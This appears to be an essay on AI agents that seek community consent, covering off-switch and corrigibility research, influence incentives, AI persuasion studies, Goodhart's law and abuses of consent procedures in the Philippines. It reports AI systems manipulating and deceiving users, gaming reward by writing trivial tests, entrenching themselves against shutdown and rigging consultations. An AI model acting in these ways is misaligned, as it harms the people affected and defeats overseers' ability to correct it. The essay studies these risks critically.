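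The human may therefore choose her actions partly to teach the robot what she wants. In one example, she can make two items, and the robot can then make either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If only her own items counted, she would make two paperclips. But the robot might then conclude that she cares mostly about paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8, when 50 of each would be worth 50. She does better to make one of each, which is worth 0.04 less than two paperclips but shows the robot that she likes them about equally. Similarly, the speakers might turn down an archive that they would mildly like, to teach the agent how much more they want a nursery. The agent would then be wrong to infer from the refusal that archives do harm.

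### How confidence weakens deference

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this reasoning to whether a machine will let people stop it. The robot can act at once, propose the action and wait for the human's answer, or switch itself off. If the human always answers in her own interest, the robot never does worse by waiting, and it does better if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad. In the nursery example, waiting gains $9 - 8 = 1$, the harm the agent avoids.

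That gain shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. If it is 95 per cent confident that the nursery is good, acting at once is worth 17.0 and asking is worth 17.1, so even a short delay could make asking the worse choice. People also make mistakes. Suppose the speakers wrongly refuse a good nursery one time in ten, but never accept a bad one. An agent that is 50 per cent confident still does slightly better by asking (8.1 against 8), but an agent that is 95 per cent confident does much worse by asking (15.4 against 17).

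Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The gain from waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}^H] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}^H]$ measures how strongly the human's approval rises with the action's true value, and $\Pr(C)$ is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. A confident robot has a small $\sigma^2$, which leaves little to offset the loss from mistaken corrections. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not show the toddler a big red off switch. That is sensible for toddlers, but an agent that has studied decades of interviews might conclude that the speakers are confused and reason about them in the same way. Free, prior and informed consent exists largely because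 officials reasoned about communities this way.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent is most useful when its uncertainty matches what it knows, and that making it more doubtful than its evidence warrants leads it to defer more and help less.

Later work has mostly added conditions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists several that the result depends on, including well-calibrated uncertainty, a sufficiently rational human and a correct starting belief. The agent must also have no other source of the same information, or it might prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide. Old interviews, or a model that predicts the speakers' consent, would be such a source. *AssistanceZero* (2025) makes the approach more practical with an assistant that helps a player build structures in Minecraft without knowing the player's goal. It also points out that the usual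 training on human ratings gives a model no incentive to stay uncertain about a user's goals and discourages it from asking clarifying questions. A village agent built on a model trained that way would not defer for CIRL's reasons unless somebody had built them in.

The 2016 game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a woman wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and her AI assistant knows which system its code was written for. Running old code on the new system does little harm, but running new code on the old system crashes the computer. If the assistant always asks, the best average result is 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. So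 even an assistant that fully shares her goals does better by sometimes not asking. Giving her more information, or letting the two exchange limited messages, can make the assistant ask even less often.

But Garber and colleagues also prove that if the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss. This is another reason consent should be informed. If an agent tells the speakers everything it knows about the nursery, private knowledge no longer gives it a reason to go around them, but telling them only a little more than before may not remove that reason.

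### Putting deference first

Deference would be safer if it did not depend on the agent's doubts. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five separate scores, for deferring to people, keeping its off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The scores are weighted so that no amount of success at the task can make up for a failure to defer. An agent that is 95 per cent sure about the nursery then waits for an answer, just as one that is 50 per cent sure does. *The Oversight Game* (2025) also does not rely on uncertainty about preferences. It studies when to call on people whose capacity for oversight is limited, which would matter in a village tired of consultations.

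Ranking truthfulness above the task rules out a letter that lies about the nursery, even if the lie would raise consent to 90 per cent. But a letter that lists the benefits accurately and omits the risks would pass Nayebi's test of truthfulness, which checks whether each statement is true. The speakers' consent to such a letter would not be informed.

Nayebi also shows that an agent can defer perfectly and still do harm if people approve bad plans. To rule this out, he relies on what Carey and Everitt call *vigilance*, which means that people stop the agent whenever, on the information they have, letting it continue would be worse than stopping it. Carey and Everitt propose writing this directly into the objective, so that the agent maximises its reward subject to three constraints: people are vigilant, the agent obeys when they tell it to stop, and stopping it does no harm, which they call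 *caution*. Without caution, an agent could take over the nursery's payroll, keys and bus timetable until the speakers could not dismiss it without harming the nursery, which would make their right to withdraw consent of little use.

Carey and Everitt admit that vigilance and caution are defined by what people truly value, and that designers who knew those values would hardly need the agent to ask. The ministry can still test caution roughly. The speakers' adviser could switch the agent off for a week each winter and see whether the children still get their lessons. Vigilance is much harder to test because it depends on what people understand about a plan, and an agent that explains the plan can influence that understanding.

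## How an agent rewarded for consent can change what a community wants

An agent that explains a plan can change what people want as well as what they understand. CIRL leaves this out because it assumes that the human's values, $\theta$, stay fixed during the game. Real people's preferences do change, and if an agent can get more reward by changing them, its objective contains an *influence incentive*.

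### Preferences that move

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP. (This is Micah Carroll, a computer scientist, and not the Carroll who helped to write the CARE principles.) An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, consists of situations, actions, a rule for how actions lead from one situation to the next, and one reward function. A DR-MDP has a whole family of reward functions $R_\theta$, one for each state of mind $\theta$ that the person could be in. Its transition rule,

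$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t),$$

gives the chances of the next situation and the next state of mind together, so an action can change the world, the person or both.

Here $\theta$ covers everything that affects how somebody rates an outcome, including beliefs and moods, so correcting a rumour and frightening people both count as changes in $\theta$. Carroll and colleagues think $\theta$ could also stand for a group's combined preferences. The agent could then shift $\theta$ by influencing the few people who are undecided.

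In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates this at −100 beforehand and at +100 once he believes the theories. They call the case *normatively ambiguous* because no course of action is best by both of Bob's views.

Suppose the ministry's agent also works in a mountain village that has never let anyone film its ceremonies. While the village is wary, it rates a year of filming at −10. Once persuaded, it rates a year at +10. Being left alone is worth 0 to it either way. The filming comes with a campaign of visits and screenings, and one year of this persuades the village, though a year without it would bring the wariness back. If the agent scores each year by the village's view at the time, the first year counts as −10 and every later year as +10. A programme of $H$ years therefore totals

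$$-10 + 10(H-1) = 10H - 20.$$

A one-year programme scores −10, a two-year programme 0 and a five-year programme 30. The agent gains from persuasion in any programme longer than two years, although the village wanted none of it at the start.

A stronger objection only delays this. If the wary village rated the first year at −100, the total would be $10H - 110$, and persuasion would be worthwhile for the agent after eleven years, which is not long for a language programme. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two possible views, where the change is certain and irreversible. If people's average reward after the change can be higher than the best they could have had without it, an agent that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

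An agent that planned only one year at a time would leave the wary village alone. But short planning fails when influence raises the agent's score immediately and does its harm later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which brings a site clicks today but later loses its users' trust. A village agent that maximized only this year's score might promise that the films will make the village famous and collect consent in spring, even if the villagers would be disappointed the next year.

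### Which view should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in the view they use to score each action. The table applies all eight to a five-year programme in the village. The last column covers the case where officials spent the previous year pressing the village until it came to favour filming, and then stopped.

| Objective | View that scores a year of filming | Village starts wary | Village starts favourable |
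|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The village's view in that year | Films, total 30 | Films, total 50 |
| Final reward | Its view at the end of the programme | Films, total 50 | Films, total 50 |
| Initial reward | Its view at the start | Stays out | Films, total 50 |
| Natural shifts reward | The view it would have had that year without the agent | Stays out | Films for one year, total 10 |
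| Constrained real-time reward | Its view in that year, but the agent may not alter how views develop | Stays out | Stays out |
| Myopic reward | Its view this year, ignoring later years | Stays out | Films every year |
| Privileged reward | One view that the designers consider correct | Depends on the designers | Depends on the designers |
| ParetoUD | Every view the village could come to hold | Stays out | Stays out |

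Real-time reward is the closest to scoring an agent on consent that the village renews every year. Final reward is more like a satisfaction survey at the end of the programme. Final reward favours filming even in a one-year programme, because if the agent has persuaded the village by December, the village approves of what happened in January. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual way of training language models on human ratings resembles this objective, since raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

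Initial reward corresponds to asking once, at the start, and treating the answer as permanent. This works well with the wary village, because a programme of $H$ years scores $-10H$ and the agent stays out. But for the village that officials have already pressed, the programme scores $+10H$, and the agent would keep scoring by that favourable view even if a visiting cousin raised doubts and the village turned wary in the third year. Its best plan would then be a new campaign to win the village back. Asking again every year would not reliably help either, because a village that the agent keeps favourable will give a favourable answer.

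Rewarding an agent according to people's initial views can even push people away from those views. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His AI assistant can motivate him to become one, but he will then hate the life. Because the assistant is rewarded according to his initial view, it gets him to write and keeps him writing, however miserable he is. A village could long to host a great festival and be just as wrong about what hosting would be like, which is partly why the right to withdraw consent exists.

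The natural shifts objective resembles the path-specific one in ignoring changes that the agent causes. But "natural" here means only that the agent is absent. If the officials kept up their pressure every year, the village would stay favourable even without the agent, so the agent would film for all five years. The objective also does not reward the agent for helping people reach a better-informed view than they would have reached alone.

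Only two of the eight objectives keep the agent out of both villages. The constrained objective forbids any effect on how views develop, which would rule out even an honest explanation. ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, is less strict. It permits a plan if people would rate it at least as highly as the agent doing nothing, whichever view they came to hold. Among those plans, it picks one that can't be made better by one view without becoming worse by another. Mending the roof of the village hall would pass if the wary village rated it at 2 and the favourable village at 3.

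The difficulty is that the views people could come to hold include those that only the agent could create. If a smear campaign could make the village hate its nursery, the nursery fails the test even if nobody runs the campaign. A more persuasive agent could create more such views, so the test allows it to do less.

Privileged reward avoids this by letting designers pick one view as correct, perhaps what the village would think if it knew everything. But the designers would have to decide what that view is, and asking for consent was meant to take that decision away from outsiders.

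Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either reward unwanted influence or are too cautious to be of much use. They show this with small invented examples, so they have not proved that every combination of safeguards would fail in a real village. But they also assumed that the designers know exactly what people want and how each action would change it, and a ministry will know far less than that.

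The ratings alone also can't show which influence is acceptable. Suppose the case involved not filming but a school that teaches in the village's language, in a place where grandparents remember teachers beating them. The grandparents rate a year of the school at −10 at first, and at +10 after seeing the children come home happy. Every figure is the same as in the filming case, yet many people would be glad that the grandparents changed their minds. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, whose story they can retell so that the influence looks desirable. Whether the influence is acceptable must therefore depend on how the change came about.

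### Do agents learn to do this?

An influence incentive does harm only if an agent finds a way to act on it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn a thumbs-up from users simulated by other models. The conversations covered therapy-style chats, travel bookings, advice on risky behaviour and political questions. The model behaved well at first in nearly all of these settings. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging drug use and theft in users who wanted encouragement. It told users that failed bookings had gone through, and it left out the bad consequences when users were unsure whether to try something harmful.

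Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy chats with only 2 per cent of users open to manipulation. The model learned to recognise these users from their backgrounds, and it manipulated them while behaving properly with everyone else. Two per cent of the 400 speakers is eight people, and if all eight switched sides, a vote of 196 to 204 would become 204 to 196. The other 392 could truthfully report that the agent had always been honest with them.

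Two remedies had mixed results. Adding safety data, even as three-quarters of the training data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy chats, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but in the booking setting the trained model then stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of travelling. A village agent banned from making false statements might stop lying about the films and start telling opponents that the meeting was hardly worth attending.

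Williams and colleagues also had the model write out its reasoning before it answered. It nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. An agent's sincere-sounding explanation of why the village needs filming is therefore poor evidence of what its training rewarded.

This early result came from small models and simulated users, whose weakness the researchers had written in. They found the same pattern in other models of up to 27 billion parameters. A milder version soon appeared in a real product, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model that flattered users. OpenAI withdrew the update in April 2025 and later explained that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Neither case involved a community's consent, but a signature on a consent form, like a thumbs-up, is a sign of approval that an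 agent can be rewarded for getting.

### How far persuasion goes

AI systems have since become more persuasive than human experts, at least by text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with a total of 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and rated the proposal again. AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In the fourth, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and a conversation with a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

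AI's advantage seems to come largely from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

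A field experiment had more reassuring results. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point over eight weeks. A second group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points. The third used only the ordinary chatbot. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anybody into an open debate.

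Outside experiments, reaching people seems to be the hard part. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that one US firm sent over 3 million texts before the 2026 midterm elections and got over 35,000 conversations, or about one for every 86 texts. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in studies have not shown up in the real world at all.

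This is much less reassuring for the village, whose people deal with the ministry's agent every week because it books the hall and pays the teachers. The agent also has a good reason to discuss the filming with them at length, so it can easily get the long, open conversation that campaigns struggle to get. But strangers' opinions on economic policy are probably easier to change than a village's feelings about its own ceremonies, and none of these experiments tested anything so close to people's lives.

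Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. But this fading does little to protect a community that gives its consent in a single evening's vote. Suppose conversations in the week before the vote raise support for filming from 44 to 57 per cent, and the gain then fades as it did in the experiments. Ten months later, support is back to about 46 per cent, but the ministry holds a signed five-year agreement. A second vote, held after the agent has not discussed filming for some months, would reveal the drop in support.

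The agent may not have to win anyone over. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but found no sign that AI could make people more confident. An opponent of filming who has become unsure may stay at home instead of objecting.

### Ways of getting a yes

The agent can change what the village wants in several ways, not all of which involve argument. It can frame the decision as a choice between filming the ceremonies and losing them, which hides the option of teaching them to the young. It can also bring up the subject in the week after a much-loved singer's funeral, when everybody wishes that somebody had recorded her.

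It can also be *selective*, by describing five villages that are happy with their films and omitting the sixth, which asked for its films back. Such selection can be slight and unplanned. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit in which 160 Americans put the same election questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, with its memory of earlier conversations switched on and off. With memory on, the answers leaned slightly towards the user's party, by 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT told people outright how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the lean seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. These are small, preliminary results, but an inspector who looked only for explicit advice would have missed the lean.

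*Inducements* work differently because they can win consent without changing what people think. Paying people to vote yes is bribery, but it is harder to object when the agent hires a doubter's grandson as a camera assistant. The job gives his grandmother a reason to keep her doubts about filming to herself.

*Dependence* takes the longest to develop. Suppose singers start routinely checking their words against last year's films. After four years, nobody can sing some of the verses without them, and the village that once rated filming at −10 refuses to stop it. The films may be no better than before, but being left alone, which used to be worth 0, has become worse because it would now leave gaps in the ceremony. Nobody has lied, and a survey would find that the village sincerely favours filming.

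### Telling persuasion from manipulation

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. False statements and false identities are clearly manipulation under this distinction. For about four months, researchers from the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and that users credited them with changing or seriously challenging a view 137 times. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed how the accounts performed identities and signalled authority. The users had asked for counterarguments, and may have received good ones, but they did not know who was arguing with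 them. An agent that wrote to the village posing as a worried granddaughter would deceive people in a similar way.

Deception alone is too narrow a test, though, because it would allow the proposal after the funeral and the singers' dependence on the films. It is also hard to apply to the experiment in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), in which 50 data analysts did a realistic task with help from an AI agent. Each of four decisions about the analysis had two defensible options. A coin toss determined which one the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The analysts did not know about the coin toss, and they chose the option the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's, and only 15 per cent mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

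The analysts received honest reasons and were free to reject them, yet most would have made the opposite choice if the coin had landed the other way. This suggests testing for *reversal*, that is, whether the same method would have moved people about as far in the other direction. If it would, their answer is weak evidence of what they want, whether or not the method counts as manipulation. Herdağdelen and colleagues could not tell whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. That may not matter much for a choice between two sound statistical methods, but it matters a great deal for the filming. The obvious precaution is to have someone else make the best honest case against the filming, with as much time as the agent gets.

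Another test is *openness*, or whether the influence would survive if people knew what the agent was after. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 60 British policy questions. Telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on all 60, by an estimated 2 points or more, while a label saying that it was an AI did little. If the agent gains from a yes, it should therefore say so at the start of any conversation about filming. But people may discount a sound argument because of who makes it, so a loss of influence after disclosure does not prove manipulation. Influence that survives disclosure does not prove much either, given how far one openly persuasive conversation moved people in the eight-week experiment.

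People also need time to check the reasons they are given. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. In a fourteen-minute conversation, that leaves less than 23 seconds to read and check each one. The village's adviser could require the agent to write no faster than a person and to submit its factual claims a week before any meeting. The agent might still be as persuasive as a champion debater, but somebody would have checked its claims.

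The village could also decide in advance how others may try to change its mind. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no direct way to express what people think about being influenced, but an assembly can easily discuss this. It might allow open meetings with a critic present, and forbid proposals in the month after a funeral and visits to individual homes. A wary village can agree to such rules without agreeing to be filmed. The rules restrict only the methods of persuasion and leave the village free to change its mind, unlike the objective that scores everything by the initial view. But the officials' earlier pressure could have shaped the rules too, so the village would still need minimum standards from outside, such as those of free, prior and informed consent.

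A defender of the agent may object to treating a change of mind as a kind of damage. Communities change their minds for good reasons, and sometimes come to value things they could not have imagined, as several Miami citizens said after sharing words in their language in 2018. Suppose the wary village sends six people, without the agent, to a valley where a crew has filmed the ceremonies for ten years. They talk to families who are glad of the films and to families who regret them. The village argues about it all winter and then votes to allow filming. Its rating has gone from −10 to +10, the same change the campaign would have produced, and an agent bound to the initial view would have to disregard the vote.

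The reply is right, and any usable test has to let this vote count. The vote passes the tests above because the six visitors heard both sides, the village had months to think, nobody hid an interest in the outcome, and the trip could just as well have made people more opposed to filming.

The agent could suggest such a trip and pay the bus fares. But the village should choose which valley to visit, because an agent rewarded for consent would look for one where few people have regrets.

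## When consultation procedures become targets

An agent rewarded for recorded consent may not have to change anyone's mind. Suppose the mountain village has 300 adults, of whom 132, or 44 per cent, favour filming the ceremonies. The agent calls the assembly in the lower hamlet, where most of the supporters live. Ninety supporters and fifty opponents attend, so the minutes accurately record 64 per cent approval, even though a private poll of the whole village that evening would still find 44 per cent in favour.

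Such a poll can distinguish this failure from manipulation. If a campaign has changed what people want, support rises in both the poll and the recorded vote. Support rises only in the recorded vote if the agent has merely arranged the procedure favorably. Rules about persuasion do little to prevent the second problem. Even if the people in the lower hamlet had heard a critic speak for an hour, the vote would still have misrepresented the village.

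### Four ways for a measure of consent to fail

The recorded vote is a proxy for consent. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways that optimising a proxy can break its connection with the goal, and only one of them requires anyone to exploit the rules.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. In the simplest model the measure is the goal plus a random error, $M = G + \varepsilon$. Suppose true support for a project averages 50 per cent across many villages, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that weather and harvests add a random error of the same size to each recorded vote. If both vary normally, the best estimate of true support in a village that recorded 80 per cent is

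$$50 + \tfrac{1}{2}(80 - 50) = 65.$$

A ministry that picks the villages with the highest votes will therefore pick some that were keen and some that were lucky with attendance. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this is the easiest kind of error to correct, because anyone who knows its size can discount the votes accordingly.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a measure reaches values at which its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. At ordinary assemblies, a vote of 80 per cent probably shows wider agreement than one of 60. But people also vote unanimously when they are afraid, as Uyghur villagers had reason to be, so a ministry that treats 100 per cent as the best result could mistake fear for agreement.

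*Causal* Goodhart happens when the ministry's own intervention breaks the link between a measure and what it is meant to indicate. Villagers who have debated a proposal thoroughly tend to keep long minutes, like the eighty handwritten pages from Colombia. If the ministry demands eighty pages from everyone and pays for a clerk, the minutes get longer without any more debate. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes the marks on a test, which doesn't help the students learn.

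*Adversarial* Goodhart involves somebody with different goals. If the ministry pays a contractor for each signed agreement, the contractor will look for the cheapest signatures. Even without such a payment, a mining company that knows the ministry accepts any recognised leader's signature can look for the leader most willing to sign.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that over-optimising a measure can be merely useless or actively harmful, depending on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. Padded meeting minutes are mostly useless, but a unanimous vote by frightened people creates a very large gap between recorded and actual consent. A ministry that keeps choosing the best-looking consultation files will tend to select places where such votes happen.

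### Certificates in the Philippines

In the Philippines, a record of consent is worth a great deal of money to a company that wants to mine ancestral land. Under the Indigenous Peoples' Rights Act of 1997, government agencies may not license a project on such land until the National Commission on Indigenous Peoples (NCIP) has certified that the community gave its free, prior and informed consent. The Act defines this as a consensus of all members under their own customary law. The company therefore has a reason to seek the certificate even if the community has not reached a consensus.

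GIZ's *Assessing Free and Prior Informed Consent (FPIC) implementation in the Philippines* (2013) reports that the NCIP had issued certificates for 309 areas by the end of 2010. Researchers for GIZ, the German development agency, worked with the NCIP on 34 case studies, half of them related to mining. They judged that the community had consented freely in about 14 cases (41.2 per cent), had consented without enough information in about 12 (35.4 per cent), and had not consented freely in about 8 (23.6 per cent).

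The researchers chose some cases at random and others because something unusual had happened in them, so these shares may not hold for all 309 areas. They also judged whether consent was free by a strict test, calling it involuntary mainly because the community was poor. The UN Expert Mechanism does not treat poverty as enough to void consent, although the researchers also found bribery, intimidation and manipulation.

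Many of the reported methods changed the record of consent more than anyone's opinion. Organisers held meetings outside the community, often to keep opponents away. They relied on leaders whose standing nobody had properly validated, and they combined the votes of two communities to produce a majority. Some people did not know what they were signing, and some signatures were forged. One signing took place in another province, reachable only by large boat, amid allegations of coercion and kidnapping. In nine cases the company had started work before it asked for consent.

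It is harder to tell how often people broke the procedural rules, because GIZ gives two violation rates for the main consent stage, 41.2 per cent in one passage and 61.5 per cent in another. Both are bad for a procedure meant to protect people. The first is 14 cases out of 34. The second doesn't match any whole number of cases out of 34, so it probably leaves out cases with too little data (16 out of 26 would fit).

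The NCIP issued new guidelines in 2012 that took up several of GIZ's recommendations, but similar complaints continued. The Legal Rights and Natural Resources Center's *On the Draft 2026 Rules and Procedure*, a briefing by a Philippine advocacy group, describes the vote on the Kaliwa Dam, held at a resort outside the ancestral land. Organisers told the elders they would get no fare home unless they voted for the dam. The elders signed attendance sheets to claim their travel costs, and the sheets later served as evidence of consent.

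Amnesty International's *Indigenous Peoples, FPIC, Business & Human Rights* (2025) reports that Ipilan Nickel Corporation began commercial mining on the island of Palawan in 2022 without the certificate, continued despite a 2023 order to stop, and eventually received it. Amnesty also found that authorities had validated representatives with no customary role while largely excluding the legitimate leaders. The company says that all cases against it have been withdrawn.

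### The 2026 revision

On 1 May 2026 the NCIP announced that it had approved revised guidelines. According to Human Rights Watch, a community must now hold its assembly within 10 days of hearing about a large project and reach consensus within 30. For a small project, the limits are 4 and 7 days. The 2012 rules set no strict deadline for the assembly and allowed up to two months for consensus.

These cuts are drastic for small projects, which in the draft of April 2026 included quarries and mineral exploration. If the approved rules count working days, as the draft did, the cut for large projects is moderate, and a community has six weeks to agree instead of about nine. In *Indigenous groups wary of weakened protections in new FPIC guidelines*, Bustamante (2026) quotes Licelle Pineda, an NCIP engineer, as saying that communities still have about 60 days. She may be adding the assembly and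 consensus periods together, which would make forty working days, or eight weeks. Datu Oscar Mansabid Sarahan, who chairs a council of Matigsalug-Manobo elders, told Bustamante that their process could once take three years, because they have to ask permission through prayer and dreams.

Critics object to more than the deadlines. The Legal Rights and Natural Resources Center notes that under the April draft the company would write the consultation report, and its signed agreement with the community would be the main evidence of consent. Complaints of coercion would not halt the process, and the NCIP would no longer have to invite independent experts. If the NCIP failed without a justifiable reason to decide within thirty working days, the project would automatically receive its approval. This last provision seems to remain in the revised rules, since a lawyer at the Center told Bustamante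 in October that section 59 risks "consent by bureaucratic default".

The draft also put community-initiated "cultural revitalization programs" in a category where officials only had to confirm that the community knew about the project. Non-commercial research, including cultural documentation, needed no consent process. An agent working under such rules would have an incentive to describe its archive as research, or to find a few villagers willing to request it in a letter.

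In *NCIP defends revised rules on securing IP consent*, Gregorio reports that the NCIP's chair, Nancy Catamco, presented the changes as a response to problems with the 2012 guidelines. She pointed to a public "transparency server", stricter disclosure by companies, clearer rules on conflicts of interest and a duty to comply throughout a project's life. Delay is also a problem. Pineda said that the NCIP is badly understaffed and that some applications take up to three years.

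Disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules would address some of the abuses GIZ found. But Pineda blamed the delays partly on companies that fail to complete their requirements, and giving villagers less time to talk does not fix that. She also said the new guidelines cannot solve the staffing problem. Amnesty's Philippine section told Gregorio that the NCIP can only investigate, monitor and recommend action against companies that break the rules, while the agency that approved the project is responsible for enforcement.

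Opposition has grown since August. *Indigenous rituals waged to deter new FPIC Guidelines* (Legal Rights and Natural Resources Center, 2026) describes rituals that people from 19 tribes held against the guidelines on 5 August. *De Lima pushes review of safeguards for indigenous communities* (Daily Tribune, 2026) reports that Representative Leila de Lima proposed a congressional inquiry. By the end of October, Bustamante was describing the new rules as having replaced those of 2012, although Human Rights Watch had argued that the NCIP must consult Congress before publishing and enforcing them. In November, critics were asking whether the rules would speed up a planned hub for AI and semiconductor manufacturing on Ayta land. In *Will the new FPIC guidelines fast-track the Pax Silica hub*, Eco (2026) interviews Mandor Matias, an Ayta farmer. Government employees had handed him a paper and offered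 him 30 pesos a square metre for his family's fields, without telling him why. He refused to sign because a signature would have looked like acceptance.

### What an AI agent would add

AI agents could run far more consultations than companies now organise by hand. Suppose an office can review 20 consultation reports in thirty working days, and companies send it 15 in that time. With agents doing the paperwork, they send 200. If projects are approved automatically when the office misses the deadline, 180 could get certificates without anybody reading their reports, even if the agents falsified nothing, unless a backlog counted as a justifiable reason for delay.

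An AI agent's speed makes the community's deadlines harder to meet. The agent can draft a hundred-page agreement in minutes and answer every objection with a new version overnight. Villagers with seven days to reach consensus may spend most of that time finding someone who can explain the first version.

The agent can also fit the procedure to each village. Suppose that true support in a village is 44 per cent, but the vote at a meeting varies around that figure with a standard deviation of 5 points, depending on who happens to turn up. The rules allow eight combinations of hall and evening. An agent that could predict attendance at all eight would choose the most favourable, where the vote would be about 7 points above true support on average. Scheduling alone would therefore raise the expected vote to 51 per cent, a majority.

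Tailored paperwork is a further problem because detail has been useful evidence that meetings took place. Somebody who wanted to fake eighty pages of handwritten minutes in 2011 would have had to invent speakers, worries and digressions, and would probably have found it easier to hold the meetings. An AI agent can invent all of this with almost no effort, including a few plausible objections to keep the file from looking too perfect.

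*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left out adversarial Goodhart, in which an AI deliberately games its target, because models were not yet powerful enough to do it. The paper warned that its results might not hold once models were. Models have since learned to do something close to it. In the 2025 experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model with ordinary training wrote tests so simple that almost any program would pass them, much like calling a consultation meeting that opponents cannot attend.

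A trick that one agent uses could also spread to others. A ministry might well give each of fifty villages its own agent and let the agents share what works. If one agent submits attendance sheets as proof of consent and the ministry accepts them, the other forty-nine could learn to do the same. Stopping the agents from sharing would slow the spread, but they would also miss useful lessons, such as which interpreter people trust.

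Agents could help communities too. The lawyer who spoke to Bustamante said that even he has to double-check the data in an environmental assessment. If the villagers had an agent that worked only for them and was not supplied by the company, it could read the company's documents overnight and explain them in the villagers' own language.

### Countermeasures and how to game them

Human Rights Watch wants the government to let communities write and enforce their own consent protocols. A protocol written before any project begins can set the venue, the notice period and who must attend, which would have ruled out the meeting in the lower hamlet. Because protocols differ, an agent cannot perfect one method and use it everywhere, but it could offer to draft protocols for free and give a hundred villages the same convenient defaults. Officials can also influence the result. MindaNews' *IPs raise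 concerns during 2026 Mindanao Inter-Regional Indigenous Peoples Conference* (2026) quotes NCIP commissioner Alberto Lagamon, who thinks formally validated Indigenous political structures would settle who signs for a community. The NCIP would help form those structures, so it would have some influence over who signs.

Independent verifiers can check whether people followed the protocol. The Daily Tribune's *Indigenous groups form watchdog to monitor implementation of IPRA* (2026) reports that Indigenous organisations, lawyers and researchers formed a network in November 2026 to monitor consultations and document violations. The network has no licences to sell, which is an advantage because those who pay for a consultation tend to expect something in return. Dialogue Earth's *Indigenous land rights can't stop commercial development in the Philippines* reports that the NCIP has no budget for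 the process and that investors often cover the costs. A company that can choose its verifier will choose a lenient one, so the ministry should draw verifiers by lot from a list that communities have approved and pay them from a common fund.

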